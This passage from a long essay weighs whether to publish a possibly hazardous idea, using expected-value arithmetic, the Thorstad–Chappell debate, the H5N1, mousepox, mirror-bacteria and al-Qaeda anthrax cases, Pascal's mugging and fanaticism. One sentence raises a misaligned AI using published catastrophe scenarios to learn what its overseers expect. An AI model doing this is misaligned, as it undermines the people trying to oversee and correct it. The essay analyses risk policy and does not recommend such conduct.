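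The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because no one would be alive to observe its destruction. After allowing for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, so the argument's conclusion was, as far as anyone can tell, still true. The case supports both halves of the formula, since experts' arguments for safety sometimes fail, but disaster can still be unlikely when they do.

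Claims about the safety of the next big machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, were even more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10^−40. That may be a fair result of a calculation, but it cannot be anyone's overall probability, since nobody's reasoning is that reliable. The collider has since run for years without harming the planet, but this doesn't show that the risk was so small, because even with a risk of one in a million, the planet would almost certainly have been unharmed.

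Doubt about an argument tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. For middling probabilities, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that adding an independent argument helps a great deal, even though each new argument might also be flawed and the checking could never be finished. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and share no assumptions, both fail only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 million. Mangano and a co-author had published something similar. They argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

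The same reasoning seems to rule out dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. An argument about a suspected hazard must therefore include a mechanism, and the value given to P(*X* | not *A*) should reflect how good the mechanism is. This is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, but 1 in 100 is far too high for ordinary research. If a million papers a year each carried a risk of even 1 in 100,000, we should expect about ten catastrophes a year.

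For the person with an idea worth 100 units, the formula supports silence less than it first appears to. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the break-even probability, so they should publish even though the safety argument might be wrong. But an argument they put together themselves in an evening might be wrong one time in ten. If the chance of catastrophe when the argument is wrong is again 1 in 100, the total risk is 1 in 1,000, and they should keep the idea private. The advice never to set the probability to zero is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the probability is above the threshold.

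### Does a 1 per cent chance need evidence?

If "not zero" could be turned into "at least 1 per cent", the calculation would favour the worst-case rule nearly every time, because 1 per cent is a hundred times the break-even probability in the example. In late 2025, philosophers argued over a similar step in relation to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

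*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) builds on the work of Ord and colleagues. If someone is 99 per cent sure of a model of the world in which only 1 unit is at stake, and gives 1 per cent to a model in which 1,000,000 units are, the expected stakes are about 10,000 units, nearly all from the model the person thinks is wrong. Even if more evidence raises their confidence in the favoured model to 99.9 per cent, the expected stakes are still about 1,000. Chappell concludes that a single credible model with very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless an equally serious possibility on the other side cancels it.

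One of the people Chappell criticised was the philosopher David Thorstad, who had argued that the "time of perils" hypothesis was probably false and the case for it inconclusive. On this hypothesis, the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Longtermists rely on it because preventing extinction now achieves little if it happens soon afterwards anyway. Chappell replied that a critic has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false.

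Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, accuses Chappell and others of assigning substantial probabilities to bold claims without offering any new evidence for them. To show that anyone could do this, Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which people of the future must listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^−100. He thinks most detailed claims about the far future deserve very low probabilities, because there are countless such claims and many of them exclude one another, so the probabilities of those claims cannot add up to more than one. The time of perils also combines several claims: that the risk is now about 10 to 20 per cent a century, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years.

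He adds that people who answer several doubts with "but there is still a small chance" have to multiply those chances together, so the overall probability shrinks with each answer. The same applies to suspected hazards. A person might give at least 1 per cent to the idea working as feared, another 1 per cent to someone capable wanting to use it if it works, and another to existing defences failing if that person tries. Each figure sounds cautious, but multiplied together they come to one in a million, a hundred times below the threshold.

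In the discussion under Thorstad's post, Chappell protested that Thorstad had misread him. He wrote that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the 1 per cent was an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. He was attacking a mistake he now called the "best model fallacy", in which people work out the stakes using only the model they think most likely. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities. David Mathers, a commenter who had at first defended Thorstad, reread the earlier paper and agreed that it did not clearly make the point.

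Chappell is mostly right about the misreading. His argument about the 99 per cent holds whatever probability the time of perils hypothesis deserves, and his post explicitly allows people to give it a vanishingly low one. But he also wrote that the hypothesis should influence people's judgments of expected value and gave little evidence for this, so Thorstad's complaint has some basis. The two positions are compatible. Chappell shows that a person cannot dismiss a suspected hazard by saying it is probably harmless, but the probability that it is harmful still needs an argument, as Thorstad shows.

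Thorstad and Chappell disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thorstad would start with a tiny probability and raise it as evidence arrives. Chappell objects that this treats one side's starting point as correct, when reasonable people differ about which claims are far-fetched. Their disagreement may be smaller for a suspected hazard than for predictions about the next million years. Nobody has seen a time of perils end, but people know something about how often poisoners succeed, how many laboratories could make a given virus and how quickly vendors repair software.

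Another commenter, TFD, found a gap in Chappell's argument. The other terms in a sum might together outweigh one very large term even if none of them is equal and opposite to it, since many moderate losses can add up to as much as one vast gain. Chappell granted that he was considering the stakes by themselves, before anyone offsets them against each other. For someone deciding whether to publish, that offsetting is most of the task, because staying silent also carries a small chance of catastrophe.

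Vasco Grilo, who took part in the same discussion, gave an example of how small guessed probabilities go wrong. Seven-year-olds are asked how gravity weakens with distance and choose from three formulas, with the exponents −2, −20 and −200. If 60 per cent choose the correct one, −2, and the others split evenly, the average answer is about −45. Even if only 3.3 per cent choose each wrong formula, the average is about −9, still far from correct. The children have no evidence for the extreme answers, but those answers are so large that even a little weight on them dominates the average. Grilo thinks people make this mistake whenever they choose the weights without considering the stakes, because they overlook how improbable an astronomically large outcome should be.

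The list of seven equally likely severities is an example of this mistake. The person gave the top value the same weight as the others because it was on the list, and would have done the same with a billion had it been listed. Grilo's remedy has a limit, because although large outcomes are often less likely than small ones, their probability need not fall fast enough to cancel their size. In the top row of the table, it does not fall at all. How fast it falls for a particular idea is an empirical question, and people who insist on a reassuring answer without evidence are also guessing.

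### Pricing imagined disasters

Someone still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and argues that decision-makers cannot wait for objective probabilities. The engineers who warned against the *Challenger* launch had no large statistical trials to go on. Risk managers usually have to work with rough figures based on experts' judgment, and they cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also an option.

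*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting better rough figures by dividing the work between people who imagine catastrophes and people who price them. The proposal is based on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. The Treasury sends insurers a detailed story, such as a car bomb that goes off at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium on a light south-westerly wind. The insurers then estimate what they would have to pay. No such attack has happened, but the story is specific enough for them to work out the losses.

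Carpenter and colleagues want regular estimates of the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. An agency writes a story about a catastrophe and gives it to a separate group with experience in insurance, who estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates with what is known about real events, publishes the story and the revised estimate, and starts on another story. A good story also includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so the exercise may also suggest defences.

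The expected yearly loss from a type of event is its frequency λ multiplied by its average loss ξ. Analysts who rely on history alone will overlook some events that an imaginative team would have thought of. If they notice only a share π of these events on their own, they underestimate the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. For example, if an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 1,000,000, the true expected loss is 1,000 a year. Analysts who notice only a fifth of such dangers would count 200 of that and miss 800.

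Splitting the work is meant to prevent the opposite error. Someone who has spent a week devising a catastrophe scenario is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters who did not write the scenario can treat it sceptically and assign it a very low frequency. In the terms of the 2025 dispute, the storytellers keep attention on the high stakes, while the underwriters require a reason for each tenfold increase in the probability they assign. Carpenter and colleagues add that a horrific result from such an exercise should not by itself trigger the strictest regulation.

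This is so far a proposal supported by a mathematical model, and the model assumes some of what it would need to show. Carpenter and colleagues take it as given that the underwriters' estimates improve as the imagined disaster gets bigger, and the underwriters calm an anxious storyteller only if this is true. If the underwriters are anxious too, the exercise can produce false alarms that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. Insurers can correct their hurricane prices after the next hurricane, but they have no such check on the price of a catastrophe that never happens. The process also cannot price catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that teams who imagine many of them may come to think they have missed little.

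Publishing the scenarios is the difficult step for an information hazard, because a detailed, realistic story about how to cause a catastrophe may be just what a malicious reader lacks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such people might learn from the exercise. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, in case a misaligned AI uses the published ones to find out what its overseers expect. A person with one suspected hazard could divide the work in the same way on a small scale, by writing the scenario and having somebody else estimate the risk, but this would still require disclosing the hazard to that person.

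## Counting the risks of withholding the idea

In the running example, publishing an idea brings 100 units of good but might cause a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm, while keeping quiet is worth zero. The zero comes from premise 5 of the argument for the worst-case rule, that withholding the idea does little harm. This premise is close enough to the truth for many ideas, but it is often wrong for the ones that worry researchers most, because information that would help someone cause a disaster tends to be useful for preventing one.

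### What silence costs

Keeping a danger secret also hides it from the people who could defend against it. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka showed, by different experiments, that H5N1 bird flu could probably become transmissible between people. By 2018 the wild virus had killed more than half of the 860 people with confirmed infections. The flu of 1918 killed about 2.5 per cent of those it infected and still caused at least 50 million deaths. A board that advises the US government recommended against publishing the two papers, and opponents of the work feared that somebody would rebuild the viruses from their sequences. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. All of Fouchier's mutations already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the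 "bad actors" here. Secrecy makes it harder for a terrorist to build the virus, but it also makes it harder to notice when the wild virus is acquiring dangerous mutations.

Secrecy also leaves other people at risk of creating the same danger by accident. The Australian government thought it safer to publish the mousepox result largely because another team might add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. During that dispute, stories circulated about researchers who had found a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and told nobody. If the stories are true, those researchers followed the worst-case rule, and other laboratories could not learn from what they had found. A second group at the same Australian institution thought that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result from earlier work. If so, the warning was less useful,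 though it may still have reached people who had not made the prediction.

Mistakes also last longer in secret. In the botulinum case, the laboratories that eventually checked the new toxin found that the existing antitoxin for type A worked against it. Lewis and colleagues add that even the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because earlier weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins widely. They think the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. The worst-case rule could therefore keep a false alarm in force indefinitely, because withholding an idea of unknown severity stops other people from assessing it.

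The loss of trust is harder to measure. Outsiders who don't know the reasons for secrecy cannot tell whether the danger is real or a pretext. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case in which the microbiologist Paul Keim called it unethical to hold back competing researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Suspicion of such motives can do damage even without proof. A late attempt at secrecy can also be worse than none, because a public dispute over whether a paper should appear draws attention to it.

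Specialists weigh these risks very differently. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers*. One wanted people to discuss threats more openly to reduce them, while another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary.

### A catastrophe on the other side

Most of these costs are of ordinary size, and a person could simply add them to the benefit of 100. But silence might also lead to a catastrophe as large as the one that publishing might cause. Let *s* be the chance of a disaster that would follow from silence and that publication would prevent. The value of publishing, compared with silence, is then

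100 + *s* × 1,000,000 − *p* × 1,000,000.

The table keeps *p* at 1 in 1,000, the case in which the earlier calculation clearly favoured silence.

| Chance of a disaster that publishing would prevent | Value of publishing before its risk | Expected loss from publishing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | +100 |

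The verdict changes when *s* reaches 9 in 10,000. The break-even probability is still 1 in 10,000, but it now applies to *p* − *s*, the difference between the two chances. This makes it much harder to use. When withholding the idea was assumed to be safe, a rough upper limit on *p* was enough. Now both chances have to be estimated, and if they are close, rough estimates can easily give the difference the wrong sign.

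Some advocates of open discussion about threats to human survival use the same formula without the 100. They value a public statement by how much it raises the chance of survival through better preparation, minus how much it raises the chance of extinction by helping people who want to cause it. Critics object that the benefits of publishing look large only in comparison with total silence. In biology, they say, the people who can act on a given risk are usually few and easy to identify, so private warnings achieve most of the good. If private warnings removed four-fifths of the 1 in 1,000 risk in the table's last row, publication could prevent only the remaining 1 in 5,000, which is worth 200. Adding the original 100 brings the benefit to 300, far below the expected loss of 1,000. The objection is a good one where the defenders are few, but it is weaker when the people who need the warning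 are scattered across hundreds of laboratories and don't know that the matter concerns them.

A catastrophe that might result from withholding the idea has to meet the same standard as one that might result from sharing it. "Humanity may need this idea one day" is as easy to invent as "a terrorist may use it". To put a figure on *s*, one has to say who would act on the warning, what they would do, and which disaster this would prevent.

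### Why two unknown dangers need not cancel

Being unable to put a number on either danger doesn't justify letting them cancel and deciding on the 100 alone. That reasoning worked for the dropped pencil, but with a suspected hazard there are particular reasons to fear both publication and silence. Publication might give a poisoner exactly the step they lack, and silence might keep the same step from the antitoxin's makers. Whether the poisoner lacks the step and whether the makers lack it are separate facts, so the two probabilities need not be equal.

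Knowing equally little about two numbers does not make them equal either. Suppose all anyone knows is that *p* and *s* each lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Publishing is worth −9,800 if *p* is at the top of its range and *s* at the bottom, and +10,000 if the positions are reversed, so the benefit of 100 hardly matters.

If the dangers balanced exactly, any small added benefit would settle the choice. But nobody in the mousepox dispute would have changed sides if told that the paper would also save Australian farmers a little grain. They faced the serious form of cluelessness that Greaves describes, rather than a tie.

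Greaves considers representing this state with a set of reasonable probability estimates instead of a single one. If publishing has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set, then publishing is better. But if one reasonable estimate puts *s* at 1 in 2,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the set includes the last two rows of the table, and the better option differs between them. Expected value then doesn't rank the two options, and picking one estimate just to get an answer would be arbitrary.

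The worst-case rule has a serious weakness here. It treats silence as the safe choice for someone in doubt, but a person who doesn't know whether the net effect is good or bad is just as unsure about silence. Legal and philosophical critics, including Cass Sunstein and Neil Manson, make a similar objection to precautionary rules in general. This ignorance doesn't justify publishing either, but it makes two other courses more attractive: finding an option whose effects are clearer, such as telling only the people who make antitoxins, and delaying the decision until more is known.

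### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

The best argument for withholding an idea may be that a person can still publish it next year but cannot recall it once it is published. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what this difference is worth for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, which cannot easily become wild again. If the decision-maker expects to learn more later, comparing the options by what is known today makes the irreversible one look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to use the new knowledge, which only the reversible option keeps.

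In the running example, when silence is safe and the risk is 1 in 1,000, publishing now is worth −900 and never publishing is worth 0. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the idea is truly dangerous, meaning that publishing it would certainly cause the catastrophe, and that a review, itself worth −10, would reveal whether it is. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the review clears the idea, and the person publishes and gains 100. In the remaining case the person keeps quiet. The average gain is 99.9, so waiting for the review is worth about 90 after subtracting the 10. That is better than publishing now or never publishing, so it is also better than the worst-case rule if that rule means permanent silence.

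If the review reveals nothing, the person faces the same decision as before and has lost 10, so waiting is worth −10. Waiting helps only if the person can learn something from it.

Real reviews fall between these extremes, and in this example a review must be very reliable to be worth waiting for. Suppose that a review never condemns a harmless idea but misses one dangerous idea in ten. An idea that passes still has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. That is the break-even probability, so publishing the idea is worth about nothing and the 10 lost to the review is wasted. If the review misses only one dangerous idea in a hundred, waiting is worth about 80. A friend's opinion that the idea "seems fine" will rarely be that reliable, and no review could be when the hazard depends on unknown adversaries.

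Withholding an idea can also be irreversible, because a warning can become less useful the longer it is delayed. If someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to build in better protection against a common kind of memory error, programmers could have avoided decades of insecure software. The same advice is much less useful now because so much of the world's code depends on the old design.

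Adding the opposite catastrophe to the example lets us measure the loss from waiting. Suppose that *p* and *s* are both 1 in 1,000 and that the disaster from silence is equally likely to strike in any of the next ten years. Publishing now is worth 100. A year's delay gives up a tenth of the protection, which is worth 100, and a review takes away another 10. If the person learns nothing from the review, they have lost 110. If it reveals the truth, waiting is still much better, because it removes an expected loss of 1,000. The argument from irreversibility therefore still holds when both sides carry a catastrophe, but it supports a short delay with a definite purpose.

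### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists had to make this decision about a danger nobody could measure. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. DNA is "right-handed", for instance, and proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids. Biologists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few had hoped to build a whole bacterium that way.

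*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its members had been sceptical at the start, and some had themselves had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", because testing it directly would mean making the organism.

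They also had to decide whether to tell anyone. In the technical report on the feasibility and risks of mirror bacteria, published with the article, they conceded that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that this is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They gave two reasons for publishing anyway.

One risk of withholding the idea was that well-meaning people might create the danger themselves. Several funders had supported work towards mirror life, and without a warning, ordinary scientific progress would probably have produced it eventually. Researchers might even have made the most dangerous changes innocently, for example by enabling the bacteria to live on the common form of glucose so that they would grow in standard laboratory cultures.

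The other reason was that malicious people could do little with the news. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. A reckless group could not manage that alone, but it might one day use components that respectable laboratories had developed. A warning could stop those laboratories from developing them, but it had to come early because technical progress was making the work easier every year.

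In terms of the calculation, the scientists judged that *s* was large and *p* was small, and that waiting would make both worse. They had already waited in the most useful way, by examining the problem in detail before they published.

The response in the next two years was mostly what they had asked for. A new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, organised meetings and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in September 2025. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants had varied views of the threat. One pointed out that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking, and another asked for a research programme to narrow the disagreement among experts. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could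 End Humanity* (2026) reports that in November researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham proposed the first method for detecting mirror organisms, based on how light twists as it leaves a sample treated with fluorescent dyes. They have not tested it yet, but could do so without a mirror organism.

*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the problem of mirror life and that governments had not yet set out policies on it. Some scientists think the alarm is overdone. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one who takes it "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara that nobody knows whether one could survive outside very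 controlled conditions. This open disagreement is a benefit of publishing, because other people can now show it if the 38 scientists who raised the alarm are wrong.

It is harder to say whether the warning has made anyone safer. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism and reported estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories say they aim to make a mirror cell. The clearest changes of mind came before publication, when some of the warning's co-authors who had worked towards mirror life decided against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Private discussion was enough to persuade them, but it could not have reached every laboratory and funder in the field. If the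 publicity has given someone a harmful idea, the evidence may not appear for decades.

### The al-Qaeda memo

Evidence of that kind did appear, by luck, in the case of al-Qaeda. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One of the files was the message about the enemy's warnings that al-Zawahiri had sent to Atef on 15 April 1999.

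*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces more of the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and very difficult to defend against, and that victims of a germ attack might not notice it for days. He attached a reading list that included articles from *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that one of the warnings he had in mind came from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

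The message is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri believed, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter American officials. It is weaker evidence that the warnings created the programme, since they probably turned an existing ambition towards biological weapons. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. In 1998, Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and the formal structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for them.

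The warnings were also partly false, which limited the harm they did. They misled the people they attracted into thinking the weapons were easy to make. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist al-Zawahiri relied on, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar because of the American-led invasion in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo was far richer, but in 1993 it managed only to spray Tokyo with a harmless strain used in vaccines.

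A more capable audience can do much more with a hint. Lewis and colleagues cite research on Japan, which learned from the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed its own and used them in the Second World War.

The two warnings differed in ways that someone with a suspected hazard can check beforehand. The mirror-life scientists were addressing colleagues who might have caused a disaster by accident, and they stressed how difficult the work would be. Cohen was addressing a television audience that included people who wanted to cause a disaster, and the officials who spoke of easily available materials made the weapons sound easy to make. Careless people need to hear about a danger to avoid it, but the same warning may enable malicious people to cause it. The mousepox paper could have reached both groups, which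 is a large part of why experts could not agree about it.

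## Deciding whether the worst case should settle the matter

Two people can agree on every probability and loss and still disagree about whether to publish, because they use different decision rules. The rule so far has been to pick the option with the highest expected value. In the running example, where the benefit is 100 and the possible loss is 1,000,000, that means publishing if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, assuming silence is safe. This rule looks much less sensible when the probability is far smaller and the stake far bigger, and someone who cannot put a number on the probability cannot use it.

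### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger writes to a researcher and claims, without giving a reason, that publishing her paper will cause a loss of 10^19 units. She puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The expected loss is then 1,000, ten times the benefit, so she should withhold the paper. If she decides that the claim is a thousand times less likely than that, the stranger can bring the expected loss back to 1,000 by claiming a loss a thousand times larger.

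Yudkowsky (2007) described a version of this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a man demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three with 7.6 trillion layers, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky argued that a threat may not become less believable fast enough to offset its growing size. Common formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it, but a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He feared that an AI built to follow such a calculation would pay, and wrote that he himself would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than do so.

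Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return the next day with many times the money in it. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, since he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep a promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

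Pascal agreed to a probability before hearing how big the promise was, even though he had recognized a minute earlier that bigger promises are less credible. Grilo warned against this mistake of settling on a probability without considering the stakes.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the threat cancels out, because the man might be just as likely to kill people if he got the money. Others answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with a stake that large the slightest imbalance decides the matter. A better reply may be that the mugger's offer stands out only because somebody made it. A person who keeps the wallet might stumble on any number of equally strange rewards that nobody has mentioned. The same reasoning that dealt with the dropped pencil also deals with the stranger's letter.

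Some worst-case arguments involve a hazard with a real mechanism, so they can't be dismissed for lacking one. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger is in a pub, wants a pint, and uses no magic. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the realistic, though minute, chance that an everyday action will affect it. Someone who wanted to silence a biologist could similarly argue that extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, and that nobody can prove a given paper would not contribute to it.

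### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers think that people should accept the conclusion. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* considers a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of success is better than the certain good if its finite prize is large enough. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10^100.

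Wilkinson also finds this counterintuitive, but he distrusts the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1 per cent risk as zero, their intuitions about much smaller probabilities are poor evidence.

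His other arguments do not assume that expected value is the right rule. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents the simplest of them. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

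Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. One can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (they call it recklessness). One can refuse a swap, and so hold that a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize. They call this timidity. Or one can deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than its starting point.

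The paradox also works with losses, and that version bears directly on the worst-case rule. The person in the running example loses 100 units for certain by staying silent. A 99.9 per cent chance of losing 1,000 seems worse, and a 99.8 per cent chance of losing 10,000 seems worse still. If every further step makes things worse, then a one in 10^21 chance of some vast loss is worse than certainly losing the 100, so the person should stay silent, and the same argument would apply if the idea were worth a billion.

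Fanaticism does not by itself supply the missing step in the argument for the worst-case rule, which is a reason why any probability above zero should be decisive. It implies that *some* catastrophe would be bad enough to justify silence at a given probability, but the one in question may not be. With a loss of 1,000,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000, a fanatic would publish like anyone else. To reach the worst-case rule, a person must also assume that the loss has no upper limit, which Weitzman and Nordhaus debated.

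Timid theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change to the raffle means that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but 1 per cent of wins save only 999. The second means that a win usually saves 100,000 people, but occasionally only 998. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and otherwise no one is saved. Each change is obviously an improvement, but a timid theory can rank the final raffle no higher than the first. Timid theories usually hold that value has a limit, and then the importance of helping people today may depend on how much good has already happened in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit is even harder to defend for harms, since an extra year of suffering does not seem less bad because there have been many others.

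Fanaticism also faces objections, as Kosonen explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Suppose a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic would give up any actual prize to play again. Now suppose a fanatic has a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra life in every prize. They know that once they learn what they have won, they will pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to the ordinary game. It therefore makes sense to pay $50 now to block the swap, which means paying to keep what they already had. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. Barrett is more confident in *In Defence of Moderation*, and argues that the better moderate theories avoid some of the objections to moderation and that the rest also apply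 to fanaticism.

People can decide what to do about an ordinary suspected hazard without resolving the paradoxes. Someone who keeps quiet because of a 1 in 1,000 risk of a pandemic is not a fanatic in any relevant sense. The paradoxes matter when the case for silence depends on the imagined catastrophe being astronomically bad rather than merely terrible. That case then relies on a principle that nobody has managed to make consistent with everything else that seems obvious.

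### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The quickest way to dismiss the mugger's demand is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some cut-off. Kosonen lists several proposed cut-offs in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which sensible men of that age ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ about the exact figure.

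Monton's main argument is that we only live once. Choosing by expected value works well over a long run of decisions, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson thinks this has some force for choices about one's own life but much less for moral choices, because the state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. Publication is a choice of that kind, since many thousands of researchers make it every year. But gains and losses average out only if people survive to make later decisions, so the long-run argument is weaker when the loss is extinction.

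The most obvious objection to a cut-off is that people disagree about where it should be. Monton's is about 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, and regulators, who need one in practice, do not agree either. Wilson (2010), in *What to Do about "Unknown Risks"*, complains that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to hold some chemicals to a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. He would accept a little under 1 in 10,000, because nobody refuses to move to Denver over its higher natural radiation, which carries a calculated lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,000. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a cut-off by arguing that nobody can be infinitely precise, so a rule that lets people ignore a probability of zero must also let them ignore one very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would let them ignore a probability twice as large, then three times as large, and so on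 up to certainty.

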